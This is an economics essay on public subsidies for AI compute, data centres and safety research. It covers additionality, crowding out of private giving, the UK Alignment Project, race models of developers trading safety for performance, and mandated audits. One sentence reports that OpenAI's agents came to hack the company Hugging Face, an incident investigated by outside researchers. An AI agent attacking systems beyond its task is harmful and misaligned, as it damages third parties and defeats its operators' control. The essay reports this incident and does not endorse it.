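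The developer always profits from this subsidy. Consumers always gain too, because the developer cuts its fine-tuning price and the companies respond by improving their products. Qian and colleagues then ask whether consumers gain more than the government spends:

net benefit = gain to consumers − cost of the subsidy

A compute subsidy can have a positive net benefit only if computing and data preparation are cheap enough and the government doesn't pay too large a share. When data is expensive to prepare, cheaper computing leads to little extra fine-tuning, so much of the subsidy pays for computing that would have happened anyway. At one point the paper recommends compute subsidies when these costs are high, which contradicts its mathematical results.

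The two companies can lose from the subsidy when computing is expensive. They pay less for fine-tuning, but they spend more on preparing data, and the developer charges them more each time a customer uses the product.

Some Chinese cities already run schemes like this. According to Qian and colleagues, Beijing covers up to 30 percent of companies' computing costs, with a budget of 100 million yuan a year, and Shenzhen up to 50 percent, with a budget of 500 million yuan. The model can't show whether these rates are too high, because nobody has measured the costs that the answer depends on.

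The model leaves out company profits when it calculates the net benefit, so a government that values them would approve of more subsidies. But the model assumes that the developer can get more computing power without anyone else losing it. While memory chips are scarce, subsidised fine-tuning is likely to displace other work.

The established developer gains in both models, whether the government subsidises it directly or subsidises its customers. Neither model uses data on actual AI prices, so they show only what could happen. But Xu and colleagues cite evidence from another market, a study of American housing by Collinson and Ganong, which found that more generous rent vouchers raised rents but did little to improve the homes or neighbourhoods of the people who used them.

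### Competition between countries

Governments also offer companies electricity, land, tax relief or investment to build in their country. If an EU country subsidises a €4 billion data centre, the gain depends on what the company would have done without the subsidy.

| Without the subsidy, the company would have built | Extra investment in the host country | Extra investment in the EU | Extra investment worldwide |
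|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €4 billion | €4 billion | €4 billion |
| The same data centre in the United States | €4 billion | €4 billion | 0 |
| The same data centre in another EU country | €4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| The same data centre on the same site | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is little good public evidence that subsidy offers have changed where AI companies locate. An announcement shows which offer a company accepted, but not where it would have gone otherwise. Wilson's study of American states suggests that research can move easily in response to tax credits, but moving between countries is harder.

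The effect probably depends on what the government offers. A grid connection may let a data centre open years earlier, which adds computing power as well as attracting the company. Tax relief provides no electricity or land, so it is more likely to change only where a company with plenty of money builds. Governments that buy shares can attach conditions, and many of the Chinese funds face rules or pressure to invest locally.

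Countries can also bid against each other for a company without changing where it locates. Suppose a company would earn €100 million more in country A than in country B, but B's government thinks hosting it is worth €150 million and offers that much. A then has to pay at least €50 million to keep the company. The subsidy works from A's point of view, because the company would leave without it. But the company ends up where it would have gone if neither country had offered anything, and A's taxpayers are at least €50 million poorer.

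The EU's state aid rules limit this kind of bidding among its members. Under these rules, the European Commission checks whether aid has an "incentive effect". In one case, Germany wanted to give €76 million to a company building a factory for chip-testing equipment. According to the Commission's *Commission approves €76 million German State aid for first-of-a-kind semiconductor testing equipment*, the company would not have invested in Europe without public support.

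This kind of test excludes the last two rows of the table, but not the second. A factory that would otherwise have been built in Asia passes as easily as one that would not have been built at all. That makes sense for the EU, but passing the test doesn't show that the world has gained a factory. The company also has a reason to misrepresent what it would have done without the aid. In the German case, the company agreed to share any profits above current expectations with the government. This limits overpayment if the project does unexpectedly well, but it doesn't prove that the aid was necessary.

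The largest recent European funding offer is for AI gigafactories. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build at least seven of them, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). The Commission offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and projected another €20 billion from private investors.

The private figure isn't an estimate of how much investment the programme will add. Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* reports that the EU will pay at most 17 percent of the capital costs, that the host country will match this, and that private partners will pay the remaining 66 percent. The private share for €10 billion of public money is therefore:

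€10 billion × 66 / 34 ≈ €19 billion

The €20 billion is roughly what the cost-sharing rule requires. The same investors might have spent some of it on data centres anyway.

Besides helping with construction, public authorities will act as a "strategic anchor customer" by buying computing time, which guarantees the private operators part of their future revenue, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*. The tender documents also list how much each participating country has pledged. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing plans for the largest sites, according to Haeck (2026) in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*.

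An earlier, informal call attracted 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *AI Gigafactories*. This shows that many groups want the money, but not that any of them would build less or build elsewhere without it. What unsuccessful applicants do next would be better evidence, as in the compute trial proposed earlier. If they build in other countries, the programme has probably affected where data centres are built more than how much is built overall. If they cancel their plans, the programme may have added data centres, but the winners may also have taken the chips and electrical equipment that the other applicants needed.

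## Whether public safety funding produces more safety research

A government that subsidises a data centre usually wants more AI activity of any kind. One that funds safety research wants a particular kind, so it has to count differently. For that government, a researcher who moves over from capabilities work is a gain, and one who moves between two safety teams isn't. If nobody else would have created the government's posts, the sum is:

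change in safety researchers = new safety posts − safety posts left empty elsewhere

Suppose a government pays for 50 safety research posts and fills 15 from outside AI, 15 from capabilities teams and 20 from other safety teams. The outcome depends on who, if anyone, fills the 35 AI posts that the last two groups leave.

| Posts the recruits left | Safety researchers | Capabilities researchers | All AI researchers |
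|---|---|---|---|
| All stay empty | +30 | −15 | +15 |
| Newcomers to AI fill only the capabilities posts | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Newcomers to AI fill only the safety posts | +50 | −15 | +35 |
| Capabilities researchers fill only the safety posts | +50 | −35 | +15 |
| Newcomers to AI fill all of them | +50 | 0 | +50 |

The gain in safety research depends only on whether people from outside safety fill the 20 posts at other safety teams. The gain is 50 researchers if they do and 30 if the posts stay empty.

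A funder who wants safety research to catch up with capabilities research does best when capabilities researchers fill the vacant safety posts, because safety research then gains 50 people and capabilities research loses 35.

Safety teams can recruit from the much larger field of AI research. If 1 percent of the 18,000 industry researchers in the American census data switched to safety, safety research would gain 180 people, equal to nearly a third of the world's technical safety researchers by one recent estimate. Funding can therefore increase the supply of safety researchers faster than the supply of AI researchers as a whole, if capabilities researchers are willing to switch.

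### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners later brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 per project if all the money went to those projects. The winners are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026).

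AISI had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. AISI expects to offer other academic grants. A student deciding whether to spend several years training in alignment can't rely on a fund that may have run only once.

If a researcher costs £150,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), the £27 million would pay for 120 people for 18 months, or fewer if some of it buys computing. That would be a large increase for a field of several hundred people if the recipients would not otherwise have worked on safety.

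The three projects that AISI chose as examples probably differ a lot in how much of their research is additional. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system called Scientist AI and training part of it to have as little agency as possible. LawZero would presumably have worked on this without the grant, though perhaps more slowly. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour. Without a grant, they might well have spent the time on a problem unrelated to AI, so more of their project is likely to be additional. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method that Silverstein had already helped to develop. They may have planned some of the tests anyway, but a grant could pay for larger ones.

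The Alignment Project's timetable made it hard to bring in new people. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), an applicant pointed out that projects had to start within two weeks of a decision expected in mid-November, which left no time to recruit. Universities could most easily meet that deadline with staff they already had. Safety research could still grow, because an economist who spends half her time on alignment adds half a safety researcher without anyone being hired. But she may return to her old subject when the money runs out, as the American biomedical researchers tended to do.

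As in the compute trial proposed earlier, rejected applicants could help to show how much of the programme's funding goes to research that would have happened anyway. But the share of the 41 rejected shortlisted proposals that went ahead would probably understate it, because the programme presumably funded the best proposals, which are the most likely to find another funder.

### Whether the partners' money was new

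The £27 million includes private money. The coalition is made up of British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and private donors such as Schmidt Sciences. At the launch, AWS and Anthropic offered computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is almost half of the £12 million that partners added after the launch. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that it invests heavily in its own safety research and wants to support ideas that people can pursue outside the leading labs. If OpenAI would otherwise have spent the money on products, the British programme brought new money into safety. If it would have given the same sum to other outside safety researchers, the programme only changed who received it. If it took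 the money from its own safety budget, total safety spending stayed the same but more of it went to independent research.

OpenAI's statement fits all of these except the last, which is still hard to rule out without seeing OpenAI's budget. The same question applies to the private donors' contributions, since several of these donors fund safety research anyway.

### Other public programmes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on how AI affects services such as healthcare and energy. The grants total about £4 million, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026).

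AISI also set up a Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000. UK AISI's *Grants* requires applicants to offer research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This tests additionality directly but weakly, because nearly every applicant can claim to need the money. AISI usually pays a month in arrears, which may favour institutions with enough money to wait, and these are better able to do the work without a grant.

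In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the National Institute of Standards and Technology gave $20 million to TRAILS, an institute run by four universities. In August 2026, TRAILS awarded just over $515,000 to five new projects (Ventsias 2026, *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition*). The projects include safer autonomous drones, a study of how people express trust in AI, and a certificate in responsible AI for public health workers. TRAILS intends these small grants to help researchers win larger ones from other funders. If they do, TRAILS could claim to have attracted additional money, but the larger grants may otherwise have gone to rival teams.

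Only some of this is safety research as defined here. The drone project probably qualifies. The public health certificate may be valuable, but it is mainly teaching, so a government that reported the whole $20 million as safety research would overstate how much it had added.

### How many people work on safety

The most detailed recent count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), an online post that lists safety organisations and estimates their full-time staff. By its estimates, technical safety staff grew from about 300 in 2022 to about 600 in 2025, and non-technical staff from about 100 to about 500. Technical work includes interpretability (studying what happens inside AI models), evaluations and the control of AI systems. Non-technical work includes policy research, but also campaigners and the staff of the European AI Office, a regulator, so the 600 is much closer to a count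 of safety researchers than the combined 1,100.

The growth since 2022 looks faster than it was, because the newer count includes more organisations. The post's trend lines show technical staff growing by 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. Working backwards from 2025 at those rates gives about 340 technical and 230 non-technical staff in 2022, or 570 in total instead of the 400 counted at the time. But the trend lines are calculated as if every organisation had always been its present size, which makes the past field look too large and growth too slow.

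The current figure is probably too low. Its compiler used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work to make what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One reader noticed that every revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the 2025 number could be 50 to 100 percent too low. If technical safety has kept growing at 21 percent a year, it has between 700 and 1,500 people in late 2026. The 120 people in the Alignment Project calculation would be about one ordinary year's growth, so nobody could detect the programme's effect in these totals.

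Another reader estimated that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, safety research has grown while becoming a smaller share of the field.

People also disagree about what counts as safety research. *PSA*, a 2026 post by two people who work on AI safety, argues that almost nobody, including the two of them, is working directly on how to align superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than humans. In the discussion of *PSA*, one alignment researcher estimated that a few hundred people do "direct alignment work". That estimate includes people who make current models more honest, because the researcher expects many of the lessons to carry over to more powerful ones. A grant for testing today's chatbots would add to safety research under this broader definition but would add almost nothing under the narrower one.

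### Where safety researchers come from

No survey seems to have traced where safety researchers worked before, which we would need to know to apply the hiring example. The careers of a few prominent people show that all three sources exist. AISI has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Much of his research there was already on safety, so his move to the government was closer to a transfer between safety teams than to a gain for the field.

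Irving moved again in 2026, when he and other members of AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, founded a non-profit called Resolution with researchers from Timaeus, another non-profit. Resolution's other senior scientist, Daniel Murfet, became an additional safety researcher when he gave up a permanent university post in pure mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus, but his move to Resolution added no one to the field.

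Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It admits that the field is short of experienced researchers who could found new organisations, and that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting them. It doesn't plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it will train few replacements itself. AISI lost the people who ran the Alignment Project, which could be one reason why it has no second round planned, but this is a guess.

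### Whether private donors give less

A public grant may add little if private donors stop supporting the same work. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that government grants reduced private giving by about 75 percent of the grants' value (72 percent in an earlier draft). A charity that receives £1 million from the government would then raise £750,000 less from private donors, so its income would rise by only £250,000.

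Andreoni and Payne attributed between 70 percent and all of the crowding out to charities putting less effort into fundraising, depending on which charities they included. Donors choosing to give less, for example because they felt they had already paid through their taxes, accounted for at most 30 percent. In some groups of charities, donors gave slightly more after a grant. Andreoni and Payne's earlier study, *Do Government Grants to Private Charities Crowd Out Giving or Fund-raising?* (2003), also found that arts and social service organisations cut back their fundraising when they received government money.

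Andreoni's later work with Canadian data found similar results. In NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, people who gave directly to a charity gave more after it won a government grant, perhaps because they took the grant as a sign of quality. The fall in individual giving came entirely from fundraising events.

These results measure each charity's income, but a donor who gives less to one charity may give more to another. Suppose a safety group wins a £1 million grant and then raises £750,000 less from its donors, who give £500,000 of that money to other safety groups. The group gains only £250,000, a crowding-out rate of 75 percent, but the field as a whole gains £750,000, a rate of 25 percent.

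AI safety also depends on a few large funders who look for projects themselves, so a charity's fundraising events matter much less. Coefficient Giving may be the largest of these funders that publishes its totals. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and probably over $1 billion in 2026. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, and Coefficient Giving committed almost ten times as much in August 2026 alone.

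Coefficient Giving shows no sign of withdrawing because governments now fund safety research. It attributes the increase in its giving to its belief that very powerful AI may come soon and its wish to prepare organisations for a wave of new donations. It might have given even more without the public programmes, and if they reduced its 2026 giving by even slightly less than 4 percent, that would offset the Alignment Project's entire funding.

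The growth in private giving creates a different problem for public funders. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages its grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes pay well above what universities and non-profits usually offer, with $52 million of the grant depending on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. If Coefficient Giving's commitments nearly triple while the number of safety researchers rises by 20 or 30 percent, the money committed per researcher more than doubles. Some of that money will buy chips or fund later years, but some will raise the pay of people who already work on safety.

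Another public grant for experienced alignment researchers would therefore compete with a well-funded private funder for the same people. Other safety groups would most likely lose staff, even if every donor keeps giving. Public money is more likely to add safety research if it funds people these donors are not already trying to hire, such as the economists in the Alignment Project.

### Whether companies do less themselves

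AI companies could also respond by cutting their own safety work. If government-funded researchers publish a good way to test models for deception, a company no longer needs to develop one. But the new method might also lead the company to do more safety work, because its staff can now run tests that nobody knew how to run before.

The evidence is too thin to show which response is larger. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on safety, and outsiders disagree about how many safety staff they employ. The 2025 count includes an estimated 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 of the roughly 600 in the field. Readers thought some of these numbers were far too low, and one put DeepMind's team at more than 40. The compiler conceded that many other employees may work on safety part of the time. Outsiders would struggle to notice if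 a company quietly cut ten safety researchers because of a public programme.

Labs also move large numbers of staff for reasons unrelated to public money. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work without a government grant. That is more people than the £27 million would fund for 18 months at the cost assumed earlier.

Only part of the transfer counts as safety research. Security work counts if it keeps dangerous models from being stolen, but much reliability work only keeps a service running. These engineers came from outside safety, so any safety work they do is a gain unless Anthropic would otherwise have hired safety staff to do it. If a government had given Anthropic a security grant that July, an evaluator comparing the company before and after would have credited the grant with all 150 engineers.

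### Why independent research may be worth it anyway

Even if companies cut one safety researcher for every one the government adds, the public may be better off, because independent researchers can do work that companies can't or won't do.

Resolution gives two reasons for staying outside the AI companies. First, it may find that alignment is harder than people hope, and it thinks outsiders can say so more loudly. Second, it believes safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that people who join with other plans get drawn into urgent problems with current models. Resolution wants to work more on theory that might show in advance whether a training method will produce a safe system. It has an interest in making this case, but OpenAI also argues for supporting approaches that researchers can pursue outside the leading labs.

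Investigating accidents is another job for outsiders. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit lab, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI could have employed him to reach the same conclusions, but other people would have had less reason to believe them.

Independence is a matter of degree, however. OpenAI paid for about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and a member of OpenAI's board sits on the project's advisory board. Resolution has only one funder so far. Outside researchers may also need access to unreleased models, and companies can refuse it. A government could give groups that depend on one donor a second source of income. This would be valuable even if it added no researchers, because the groups could then publish findings that their main funder disliked.

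The argument is weaker for research that can only be done inside a company. Someone testing a new way to train the largest models needs those models and the chips to run them. If a public grant moves that person to a university that has neither, they stay in the field but can't do much of that research.

### Safety work that also advances capabilities

Critics of safety funding sometimes object that it speeds up the technology it is meant to make safe. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Irving helped establish it at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique. The method also helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT.

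The Stanford project in the Alignment Project could similarly advance both safety and capabilities. Training adjusts a model step by step until it performs well, but with current methods nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions it will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method should reach different solutions with known probabilities, so developers might be able to steer training towards safer ones. But the researchers will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, any company could use the change to build more capable models sooner.

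A small effect of this kind could outweigh the loss of staff in the hiring example. If a safety project draws 15 people from capabilities teams but publishes a method that makes 10,000 other capabilities researchers 0.5 percent more productive, capabilities research gains the equivalent of 50 people and loses 15. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has measured the effect for a real safety programme.

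The objection is strongest when companies would have taken a long time to find the method themselves. If they would have found it six months later, the grant has brought capabilities forward by six months at most. Companies have strong reasons to look for faster training methods, so they would probably have found many of them soon without the grant. They have less reason to look for ways to steer a model away from dangerous solutions, so funding that part of the same project may add much more research that would not otherwise have happened.

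A safety method is also more likely to be used if it improves the product. A company may ignore one that makes its models slower but adopt one that makes them more reliable. A funder who refused every project with some benefit for capabilities would probably have turned down research on human feedback, along with whatever it has done to make today's models follow instructions. A more practical rule is to compare how much a project would help capabilities researchers and safety researchers, and to check the most sensitive findings before publication, as Resolution plans to do with research that could serve both purposes.

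## Which subsidies serve safety best

A government could also try to make AI safer by making computing power cheaper, hoping that developers will spend some of the savings on safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) used a mathematical model to work out when this would help, and found that it can easily backfire.

### Cheaper computing in a race

In the model, developers compete to build a powerful AI system. Each one decides how much compute to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety:

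performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B describe how good the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve as compute grows. θ describes how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer does more safety work.

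The model measures safety as odds, so a score of 9 means a 90 percent chance of not causing a disaster. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's performance. In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, which destroys the prize and harms them all. If winning is worth 1, each developer tries to maximise:

payoff = chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × cost of disaster − spending on compute

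Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If θβ is larger than α, the gain in performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work raises it. When developers are equal, more expensive compute therefore increases safety if and only if θβ is larger than α.

In this example, two equal developers have α and β at 0.5 and θ at 1.5, and a disaster costs each of them half the value of the prize. At the starting price, each spends half its compute on safety and has a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. The chance that neither causes one is 81 percent, so the chance of disaster is 19 percent. Solving the model's equations for these invented values gives the following results.

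| Subsidy | Chance of disaster | Public cost, as a multiple of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 0 |
| Half-price compute for both developers | 20.1% | 0.16 |
| Half-price compute for one | 19.3% | 0.08 |
| 90% off for one | 18.6% | 0.58 |
| 99% off for one | 15.2% | 4.3 |
| Half-price compute for both, for safety work only | 16.8% | 0.07 |

When compute is half-price for both, each developer more than doubles its safety compute but also uses 79 percent more compute for performance, and the risk rises. If θ were 0.5 and the starting risk were unchanged, the same discount would reduce the risk to 17.2 percent.

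A modest discount for one developer also does slight harm, because its rival moves some compute from safety to performance to keep up. A huge discount has the opposite effect. With a 99 percent discount, the favoured developer wins 82 percent of the time, so more performance would gain it little. It uses 12 times as much compute for performance as before, but 96 times as much for safety. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. In this example, though, even a subsidy worth four times the prize leaves a 15 percent risk of disaster.

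The last row extends the model, since Jensen and colleagues studied subsidies that developers could spend on either safety or performance. Its subsidy is the cheapest in the table and does more good than covering 90 percent of one developer's costs. Developers still use 22 percent more compute for performance, because cheaper safety lets them race harder.

### Choosing which developer to help

Jensen and colleagues found that a government should usually help the most careful developer if that developer is much more careful than its rivals, meaning that it thinks safety is much harder to achieve. A rival that thinks safety is trivially easy will do little safety work however cheap compute becomes. But this result holds only when the winner of the race is the only developer that can cause a disaster.

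Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rival often reduces safety. The rival reacts strongly to falling behind by cutting corners, and the favoured developer may not be able to make up for that. If the rival receives the subsidy instead, it is under less pressure to race, and the careful developer gives up less safety to catch up than the rival would. Jensen and colleagues also found many cases where subsidising the less careful developer was better when they defined a careful developer as one that expects a disaster to be worse.

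Similar reasoning applies to skill. If capable systems are much harder to make safe, helping the developer better at improving performance is usually safer than helping the weaker one, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap, and close rivals have the strongest reason to cut corners. But where the conflict between performance and safety was strongest, subsidizing nobody was safer still.

The model's most important assumption is that the prize has a fixed value. If developers also want more capable AI for its own sake, or want it sooner, a lead won't make them relax as much, and a very large subsidy may never make disaster unlikely. The model also assumes that developers can buy as much compute as they like at their own price. While memory chips are scarce, some of the favoured developer's chips would otherwise have gone to its rivals, so the gap between them would widen faster than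 the model predicts.

The effect of a general subsidy depends on θ, which nobody has measured for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues also didn't prove their claims, but tested them by computer for many combinations of values. The model is a good reason to doubt simple rules about whom to subsidise, but a government can't use it to choose a developer.

One of its mechanisms has some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's last move. However, they were playing a game, and a company's managers have far more at stake.

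Based on a later model, extra safety spending may reduce risk less than limiting capabilities research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that three racing labs spend 5 percent of their compute on safety and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Making them all spend 25 percent on safety lowers the risk to 53.6 percent. A common limit on capabilities research, set at the level that is best for the labs as a group, lowers it to 4.1 percent. The 75 percent comes from a scenario rather than from data, and Gan also assumes that five times as much safety compute produces safety knowledge only about 1.6 times as fast. If safety research were more productive than that, subsidizing it would lower the risk more.

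### Ways to pay for safety work

A government that wants safety research can pay for it directly or require companies to buy some. Each method depends on a different scarce input.

| Method | Scarcest input | Likely deadweight | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project grants | Experienced researchers | High at established safety groups, lower for people from other fields | Other safety teams lose staff |
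| Training and fellowships | Mentors' time | Students who would have entered the field anyway | Mentors do less research themselves |
| Compute reserved for safety | Chips and the engineers who run them | Machine time that recipients would have bought | Other users wait or pay more |
| Salaries at public institutes | Senior researchers | Low if nobody else would create the posts | High, as companies and non-profits lose staff |
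| Prizes and purchase commitments | Goals that a funder can define in advance | Results that teams would have reached anyway | Teams drop other work or duplicate each other's |
| A legal duty to buy audits | Qualified auditors | Audits that companies already commission | Evaluators leave research for auditing |

The best evidence on *project grants* comes from outside AI, and it is mixed. The energy grants that Howell studied helped small firms a great deal, but narrowly winning an NIH grant did little to raise a scientist's output. One plausible reason is that good biomedical scientists can often find other money. Established alignment groups in 2026 probably can too, so a grant is more likely to add research if it goes to an economist or mathematician who has never worked on safety.

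*Training* increases the supply of researchers, as Romer wanted, but only if somebody has time to teach them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) directs newcomers to MATS and SPAR, two programmes that pair them with mentors for a first research project. Suppose a mentor spends a fifth of a year on two students, one of whom would have entered the field anyway. The field gains one researcher and loses a fifth of a year of the mentor's research, which is an excellent trade if that researcher stays for several years.

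The evidence that mentors matter is indirect. When AI professors left North American universities, fewer of those universities' later graduates founded AI companies. A training programme with more good applicants than places could learn more by admitting them by lottery and checking a few years later who works on safety.

*Reserved compute* has the best evidence of a direct effect on research. Scientists who received a larger share of the time they needed on XSEDE's supercomputers wrote more papers, though mostly in fields other than AI. Reserving compute for safety research would shift computing towards safety even if it added no machines, which may be enough for the funder. But the same experiment can serve both safety and AI development. A team that wants to make training faster can describe its work as research into how training goes wrong, and the people allocating the machines may not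 be able to tell the difference.

*Public salaries* buy things that a grant can't, such as staff who can advise ministers or test models on the government's behalf. They are a poor way to enlarge the field quickly, because government institutes mostly want people who already do similar work. Staff may also leave, as members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team did to start Resolution.

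*Prizes* reward only success, so somebody has to fund the research before anyone wins. If five teams each have a 20 percent chance of a £1 million prize, each expects to win £200,000 on average and won't want to spend more than that. Teams without savings can't enter, so a prize favours the groups that need public money least. A prize also needs a goal that judges can check. A government could describe a tool that detects a known type of deception, but would struggle to define a solution to alignment. A promise to buy a working tool has similar limits, although a guaranteed customer may help a new company raise money. Of the six methods, this one has the least evidence for safety work.

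Training newcomers and reserving compute for researchers who can't afford it look like the best ways to add safety research. Project grants can work as well when they attract people from other fields. Public institutes and audits do less to enlarge the field, and the main reasons to fund them are their independence and their access to information that companies don't publish.

### Making companies buy audits

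In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models. The requirement, in SB 315, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, these companies must hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of these models, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

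The duty creates demand for safety work at little public cost. It also gives people about 18 months' notice, much like an advance commitment to buy chips. That demand seems fairly secure. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 110 to 0 in the Illinois House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. A federal regime could replace the state's audit rules only if it also required independent audits. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would license organisations to do these audits, and that Virginia is studying a similar system.

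But the new demand is for auditors, and it may draw people away from research. If ten companies each needed eight auditors for half a year, that would take the equivalent of 40 full-time staff, or 3 to 6 percent of the 700 to 1,500 people who may now do technical safety research. Companies required to buy an audit can't skip it when fees rise, so research groups would lose staff unless new people enter the field.

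In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose recruiting academics to audit part-time. Graduate students, postdocs and professors already have many of the technical skills, and extra training could prepare them for the work. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding more audits than the field can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. A government that imposes the duty therefore has good reason to fund training before 2028.

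Some of the audits will be deadweight, because Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI already committed to safety controls and audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord has no penalties, however, and Gan points out that it sets no limit on the speed of development. The Illinois penalties are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, so bad publicity may worry it more than the fine.

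The audits may also add little research. They check whether a company meets the law's requirements for a published safety framework, including whether it follows its own procedures. An audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it won't produce a better test. A company with an undemanding framework may also find it easier to comply.

Rules can still make companies invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model of an AI provider and the businesses that use its system. The provider may invest too little in safety because it isn't fully paid for the benefits to those businesses. Requiring a minimum safety level raises investment, but a strict minimum cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic language or bad advice, and Tsoy excludes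 catastrophic risks. Companies have even less reason to prevent those on their own, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

### Conditions on grants

Funders often attach conditions to make sure that their money adds something. Recipients can meet most of them without doing any extra work.

*Matching* requires a recipient to raise money from other sources, which could discourage charities from cutting back their fundraising when they win a government grant. But a safety group with £4 million from donors can name £1 million of that as the match for a £1 million grant. If the rule accepts only new donations, the group can ask a regular donor to delay this year's gift until the matching period opens. A donor who does give more may take the money from another safety group.

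Highway funding shows that a matching requirement doesn't guarantee additional spending. American states usually have to pay part of the cost of federally funded roads. Yet the Congressional Budget Office assumes, based on highway studies, that federal investment partly replaces state investment. A state that already spends far more than the required share can meet the condition and still spend less than it had planned. The requirement is harder to meet without new spending when the recipient has no similar spending to count towards it.

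*Maintenance rules*, which forbid recipients to cut their existing budgets, work badly in a growing field. Suppose a lab spends £10 million on safety and plans to spend £12 million next year. If it accepts a £2 million grant and keeps its own spending at £10 million, it obeys the rule, but total spending is £12 million, the same as it would have been without the grant.

A lab can also relabel existing spending as safety, by moving engineers who keep its service reliable into the safety budget. Chinese companies similarly relabelled expenses to claim tax incentives. A better rule would require safety to keep at least its current share of the lab's research staff and compute, with definitions fixed before the award. Auditors could check this at a large company. The same rule might harm a small non-profit, which could lose its public grant just after losing a major donor.

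*Multi-year terms* give students time to train and let labs offer jobs that are worth moving for. Without them, a funding increase can be followed by a squeeze, as happened after the NIH's budget doubled. Longer grants also commit money to people who may prove unproductive, or who could soon have found private funding. A funder could promise five years but review the work after two, and give at least a year's notice before stopping. These terms don't by themselves make the work additional, because a lab can use a five-year grant to replace its own money for five years.

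Favoring topics that companies neglect addresses deadweight most directly, because a company is unlikely to pay for work it has no use for. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies' research is most influential in model alignment and testing before release. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. About 35 percent were on interpretability, 19 percent on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and 18 percent on alignment training. Only 0.8 percent used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4 percent audited a system.

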